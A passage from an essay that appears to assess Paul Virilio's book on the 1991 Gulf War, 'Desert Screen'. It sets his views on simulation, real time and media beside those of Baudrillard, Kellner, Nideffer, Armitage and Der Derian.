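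This argument is more serious than the title suggests, but it depends on a narrow definition of war. In ordinary usage a one-sided war is still a war, and Iraq shot back. The failure of the Patriot battery at Dhahran also contradicts Baudrillard's claim that "no accidents occurred in this war". The philosopher Christopher Norris accused him of abolishing the difference between truth and falsehood. Patton replies that Baudrillard makes plenty of factual claims. Still, Baudrillard tells readers "do not seek to re-establish the truth" because they lack the means, so Norris had some reason to object.

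In the second essay, Baudrillard discusses Virilio by name. Virilio speaks of a revolution of real time, but Baudrillard prefers "involution", meaning that when an event is broadcast instantly, it collapses into the information about it and disappears. He calls their opinions "diametrically opposed". He says Virilio had bet on escalation towards catastrophe, while he himself had bet on deterrence and a war that would stay virtual indefinitely. He reports that they concluded the war was moving in both directions at once.

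Virilio was less conciliatory. He told Der Derian that his friend's thesis was "negational" and that he had criticised his friend for it. He objected to the denial that the war had happened, and answered by explaining where it had happened, calling it "a world war in miniature" and "fractal", meaning local and global at once. In *Cyberwar, God And Television*, an October 1994 interview with the artist Louise Wilson, he said that the Second World War had spread across the world in space, while the Gulf War was extremely local in space and global in time.

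This only partly answers Baudrillard, who had not claimed that nothing happened. Virilio's own view is also close to the one he rejects. He told Wilson, "The site of defeat or victory was not the ground, but the screen." Baudrillard had said nearly the same in his first essay. Nideffer, who wrote about the television coverage, summarises that essay as placing the war's strategic site on the world's television sets. Virilio even described the fighting to Der Derian as "without many deaths, without many consequences". Official estimates at the time put Iraqi deaths at around 100,000, though later estimates are lower and vary widely. Baudrillard pays more attention to the dead in his third essay than Virilio does here.

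Baudrillard and Virilio differ more clearly over why viewers saw so little. In his second essay, Baudrillard writes that images were absent because so indefinite a war was impossible to depict, and that their absence was "neither accidental nor due to censorship". Virilio blamed the Pentagon's control of the video. The press pools and Alpert's rejected film support Virilio's explanation, since there was plenty to film and people decided not to show it. By his third essay, Baudrillard too was writing that "the images are censored".

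Baudrillard and Virilio disagreed about simulation. For Baudrillard, a simulation is an image or model that no longer represents anything separate from itself, so the real and the virtual merge. Virilio told Wilson that he preferred the word "substitution". A person can hold a real glass, or can put on a glove fitted with sensors and hold a virtual one. For Virilio, the two glasses do not merge but exist as two realities side by side, either of which can take the other's place. He gave the example of flight simulators, which were built to save fuel. Hours spent in them came to count towards a pilot's experience as if they had been flown in the air. Virilio called virtual reality "the accident of reality itself", and said that the day it became more powerful than actual reality would be "the day of the big accident".

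The choice of word settles little, since Baudrillard himself had written of "substituting signs of the real for the real itself", in a passage that Nideffer quotes. It matters more whether the two realities have merged or exist side by side, because only if they are still separate can someone with time and access compare the television war with the war in the desert. GAO's auditors made that comparison for the air campaign and published their full results six years after the broadcasts.

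## How the book was received

Mulder and Wetzel reviewed the French edition in January 1992, five years before GAO published those results. They call the book curious and exciting. They think Virilio is at his best on military strategy, which he analyses almost with enthusiasm, and less convincing when he applies the same ideas to civilian life. They suspect that he cannot imagine any democracy other than the ideal that developed during the twentieth century, and that he treats its French version as the end of history "for lack of something better", so all he can do is defend it.

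They pose their own suggestion as a question, "is democracy possible without deterrence?", and wonder whether democratic thinking in the West had depended on the Cold War standoff. If it had, Virilio was defending something that a military arrangement had helped to create. They do not develop the idea or describe another kind of democracy, but they have found a gap in his argument, which assumes that democracy needs slow deliberation. If people could govern themselves well in some quicker way, real time would threaten only one form of democracy. Virilio has the better case on the decision to go to war, though, since it is hard to think of a form of self-government that would not benefit from time to check the facts.

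The reviewers' praise for the military analysis is less convincing now. They repeat the early figure for the accuracy of cruise missiles without questioning it, and later audits weakened this part of the book more than any other.

Virilio also says, in Virilio and Armitage, that high-ranking French officers asked him to discuss his work on the logistics of perception and the Gulf War because it was so accurate. They wanted to know how he could have written *War and Cinema* in 1984 when the events were only now taking place. He replied that this was their problem, because they had not been doing their job properly. This is his own account, given about nine years after the war, and he does not name the officers. If it is accurate, some French officers took the supply of images seriously as a military problem, though they may not have agreed that communication weapons outranked bombs.

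In the same interview he says that events have proved the 1984 book "totally correct", because almost every conflict since then has involved the logistics of perception. One of his examples is Lebanon, where Israel used cheap drones to track the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. But every army needs information about its enemy, so almost any war would confirm the book by this standard.

### Kellner's criticisms

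Much of the criticism that bears on *Desert Screen* is about Virilio's work as a whole. The American critical theorist Douglas Kellner does not discuss the book in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, although he had published his own study of the war's television coverage, *The Persian Gulf TV War*, in 1992. He admires Virilio's work on war and military technology but objects that Virilio uses military technology as the model for all other technology.

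Kellner first accuses Virilio of military-technological determinism, the view that weapons and the organisations that build them drive history. Virilio rejects the Marxist view that economic relations do so, but Kellner thinks he simply puts the military in their place. As Kellner reads him, people adapt to each new weapon but never redirect the process. *Desert Screen* comes closest to this determinism where Virilio expects logistics to prevail over political argument. The Gulf War gives Kellner's criticism some support, because people sometimes chose not to use technology they had. Schwarzkopf stopped approving Tomahawk strikes, and the military made reporters with satellite telephones wait for couriers.

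Kellner also finds that Virilio neglects capitalism. Companies develop technology for profit, yet Virilio blames the military and perhaps the state. He could have used an example from the war. General Electric, which made imaging systems for military flight simulators, also owned NBC, the network that refused Jon Alpert's film of bombed areas in Iraq. The accounts of Alpert's case don't show that this affected the decision, but a theory built on speed gives a reader no reason to look for a connection. Virilio did pay some attention to money. He told Der Derian that the countries with weapons of mass destruction had put their technology up for sale "for reasons of the market", and that he wanted a political economy of speed in addition to one of wealth. But he wrote a great deal about speed and very little about wealth, so the charge of neglect is fair.

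The third criticism is that Virilio leaves no room for people to put technology to other uses. Kellner describes technology as a "contested terrain" over which governments and corporations struggle with individuals and social groups. Computers began as large, centralised machines built mainly for military purposes, and the Internet grew out of defence research. By the 1990s people had computers at home, and Kellner hoped that groups shut out of broadcasting would use the Internet to take part in politics. He also saw dangers, including near-monopolies in software and the loss of community.

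An example that Virilio gives in Virilio and Armitage fits Kellner's view better than his own. In March 1991, days after the ceasefire in the Gulf, an ordinary citizen with a video camera exposed police violence by filming Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King, a black motorist. More than a year later, people rioted over the outcome of a slow legal process, in which a jury had failed to convict the officers. Virilio says that the riots broke out within hours of the tape's broadcast, and he compares the people who sent such tapes to CNN to a pack of wolves.

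### Virilio's answers and his defenders

Several of Virilio's remarks can serve as replies, although he made most of them before Kellner wrote. In the 1997 interview with Der Derian, he denies being simply against technology and calls himself "an amateur of technology", which in French can mean a lover of it. He compares himself to the biblical Jacob, who believes in God but has to wrestle with the angel to remain a free man. He says people should be atheists of technology, by which he seems to mean that they should use machines without worshipping them. These remarks show that he did not want to do away with machines, but they do not answer Kellner's complaint that he never describes a good use for the new ones.

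Another reply comes from his conversations with Lotringer in the early 1980s. "I don't claim to define the situation, I try to reveal tendencies," he said. Kellner quotes the remark and accepts the tendencies Virilio lists, including the importance of speed and logistics in war, as his lasting contribution. This reply answers some objections to *Desert Screen*. Guided weapons made up a small share of the munitions in 1991, but Virilio could still have been right about where armies were heading. The reply does not justify his statements about what had already happened, such as the claim that Iraq had become completely visible before the first raid.

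Ian James defends Virilio by reading his claims as a critical "what if?", an invitation to consider where a development might lead. This reading suits the passages on tele-action, which concern the future, but it doesn't help a reader who asks what won the war in Kuwait, which is a question about the past.

Virilio also said he wanted politics restored. He told Lotringer, "I fight against the disappearance of politics," and in 2000 he told Armitage, "Resistance is always possible!" He thought resistance should begin with a democratic "technological culture". He said that societies had developed a literary and an artistic culture but nothing comparable for technology, that even some defence ministers lacked it, and that this was why society had no control over technological change. These remarks count against the charge of determinism in its strict form, since it makes no sense to call for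 resistance to something inevitable. Armitage, in *The Theorist of Speed*, says that Virilio's politics "are not defeatist" and that he tried to practise resistance himself. After he retired from teaching in 1998, he worked with organisations that housed homeless people in Paris.

This proposal is weak as a political programme. A public that understood jamming and satellites would ask better questions at a military briefing, but it would still need a parliament, a court or a press with access to the answers. Kellner is therefore right that Virilio names no force capable of changing how technology develops. The proposal also stays close to the position that Mulder and Wetzel criticised, because informed citizens debating policy are part of the democratic ideal Virilio already held.

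Armitage offers a more radical defence in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, a survey of Virilio's thought. The survey was written before *L'Écran du désert* appeared in English and mentions the book only briefly. Armitage doubts that theorists would gain much from trying to establish the "truth" of Virilio's ideas, because he regards them as ethical and emotional responses to a technological culture. He also quotes Virilio's complaint that in France there is "no tolerance" for irony, wordplay and arguments taken to excess.

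This approach suits *Desert Screen* badly, though it would be reasonable for a phrase such as "the speed of light becomes the world". Virilio was writing for newspapers about a war in progress, and he gave his readers numbers and explanations of how weapons worked. Anyone who claims that events have proved him totally correct also accepts that they could prove him wrong.

Armitage also reports criticism from the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, who discuss Virilio in *Intellectual Impostures* (1998), a book about the abuse of science by philosophers they call postmodern. Armitage replies that Virilio was not a postmodernist but a practising Christian and humanist who drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. This corrects the label but does not address how Virilio uses physics. The problem is less serious in *Desert Screen* than in his more speculative work,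 because the book's military argument depends only on the fact that signals travel much faster than bombs or tanks.

The Marxist geographer David Harvey complained that Virilio's "frenetic writings" imitate the acceleration they describe. Kellner likewise asks whether a critic of speed should sometimes slow down and set out his position more carefully. Virilio answered that he worked by stopping one line of thought to start another, and that he believed in suggestions rather than explanations. The complaint is stronger against a book of war journalism, because Virilio warned that live news leaves no time for checking but published his own analysis during the bombing.

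### Whether the war was new

In *Navigating the Cyberspaces of Virtual War*, a chapter from the mid-1990s, Nideffer argues that critics who saw the Gulf War as fundamentally different from earlier wars because of its machines were "sadly mistaken". He calls the war an extension of everything that had gone before. His criticism is of critics in general, and Virilio appears only in the reference list, with two earlier books.

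Nideffer's main example is the simulator. Inventors were patenting flight trainers by 1910, but the first ones resembled fairground rides. The Link Trainer, introduced around 1930, used pneumatics to reproduce some of the sensations of flying. Before the 1991 war, pilots of stealth aircraft practised their raids on Baghdad in simulators that used satellite maps of Iraq. Nideffer sees this as a single development over eighty years, with better equipment at each stage. He adds that talk of intelligent weapons encourages people to shift responsibility onto machines, when human beings waged the war for human purposes.

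Virilio can accept much of this history. His own account of military vision runs from the hilltop to the satellite and could easily include the simulator. He differs from Nideffer in claiming that the use of signals moving at the speed of light was a historical break. That break is hard to date to 1991, because generals in the First World War were already commanding at a distance through an electrical signal. Der Derian (2000), in *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, points out that the telephone let them send hundreds of thousands of soldiers to their deaths from the relative safety of a château. The Gulf War added pictures from the weapons and a live worldwide audience, a narrower change than the one Virilio claimed.

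Others reached similar conclusions without Virilio. *Cybernetic War*, an article published in the American libertarian magazine Reason in April 1991, calls the conflict the first cybernetic war and does not mention him. "Cybernetic" comes from the Greek for a helmsman, and the article argues that a commander, like a helmsman, needs to know the route and control the vessel. This explains why the coalition relied on satellites and bombed command centres, "in effect, blinding enemy commanders", and why both sides wanted to manipulate civilian telecommunications. Virilio's fourth front combines the same elements.

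The article is more hopeful than Virilio was. Its author expected precise weapons to spare civilians and small professional forces to make conscription unnecessary. Specialists could develop weapons in peacetime, so the rest of society would not have to mobilise. Virilio saw the same peacetime work as pure war. The article also warns of "creeping militarization" and of leaders who go to war more readily because they do not feel the consequences. It ends by acknowledging that cybernetic war may be another form of total war.

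The agreement between Virilio, in Paris, and the American magazine is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both were watching the same briefings and largely took the precision of the weapons on trust. It does suggest that a reader could get the idea of a war decided by information from the news coverage, without any theory of speed. Virilio added the long history behind the idea and the fear of what it would do to politics.

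### Later uses of his ideas

*L'Écran du désert* was soon cited in French academic writing. *Le nouvel ordre mondial*, a paper on the "new world order" that American leaders proclaimed around the time of the war, cites it in describing that order as primarily one of communication, in which the world's news becomes more uniform as its sources merge. The paper departs from Virilio's emphasis on technology, arguing that technology alone does not explain this, and looks for the causes in a series of political events, including the Watergate affair.

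In English, Virilio's reputation grew mainly through other books. Reviewing *Crepuscular Dawn*, Virilio's 2002 book of conversations with Lotringer, Sean Cubitt wrote that Virilio was becoming "an obligatory citation" for many social and media theorists. Armitage names the philosophers Slavoj Žižek and André Gorz among those Virilio influenced, but they used *The Art of the Motor* rather than *Desert Screen*.

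Der Derian went furthest in developing ideas close to those in *Desert Screen*. In his 2000 article he places Virilio "at the head of the pack" of the Paris philosophers who influenced him, though he cites *Pure War* and his own anthology, *The Virilio Reader*, rather than *Desert Screen*. He proposes the term "virtuous war" for a kind of war the United States was learning to fight. A state wages such a war from a distance, suffers few or no casualties, and believes it has a moral duty to fight. He counts the Gulf War and the Kosovo air campaign among the early examples.

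He takes from Virilio the importance of real time and the worry that soldiers and civilians increasingly see war on similar screens. He also asks whether the new military networks could suffer a system-wide accident, an idea close to Virilio's integral accident. But he also did his own fieldwork over seven years, watching digitised exercises in the Mojave Desert, tank crews training on linked simulators in Kentucky, and American troops in Germany rehearsing their intervention in Bosnia. He interviewed officers up to the rank of NATO's supreme commander.

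He later made two changes to the theory. First, he argued that new technology does not make a revolution by itself, but might do so when a government combines it with a moral mission, such as spreading democracy. The reasons that leaders give for a war therefore become part of the explanation. Second, he extended the concept of the military-industrial complex to include the media and entertainment industries. Marines were training on the video game *Doom*, and the Pentagon and Hollywood were setting up a joint institute in Los Angeles at a cost of more than $40 million. This second change partly answers Kellner's complaint about capitalism, because it gives companies their own reason to make war and entertainment look alike.

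Der Derian also considers the dead, whom Virilio largely left out. He gives the American toll as 270, more than half of them killed in accidents, and observes that most people could not say how many died on the other side. He writes that virtuous war is "still about killing", and that its particular danger is that it hides the killing from the people in whose name it is done.
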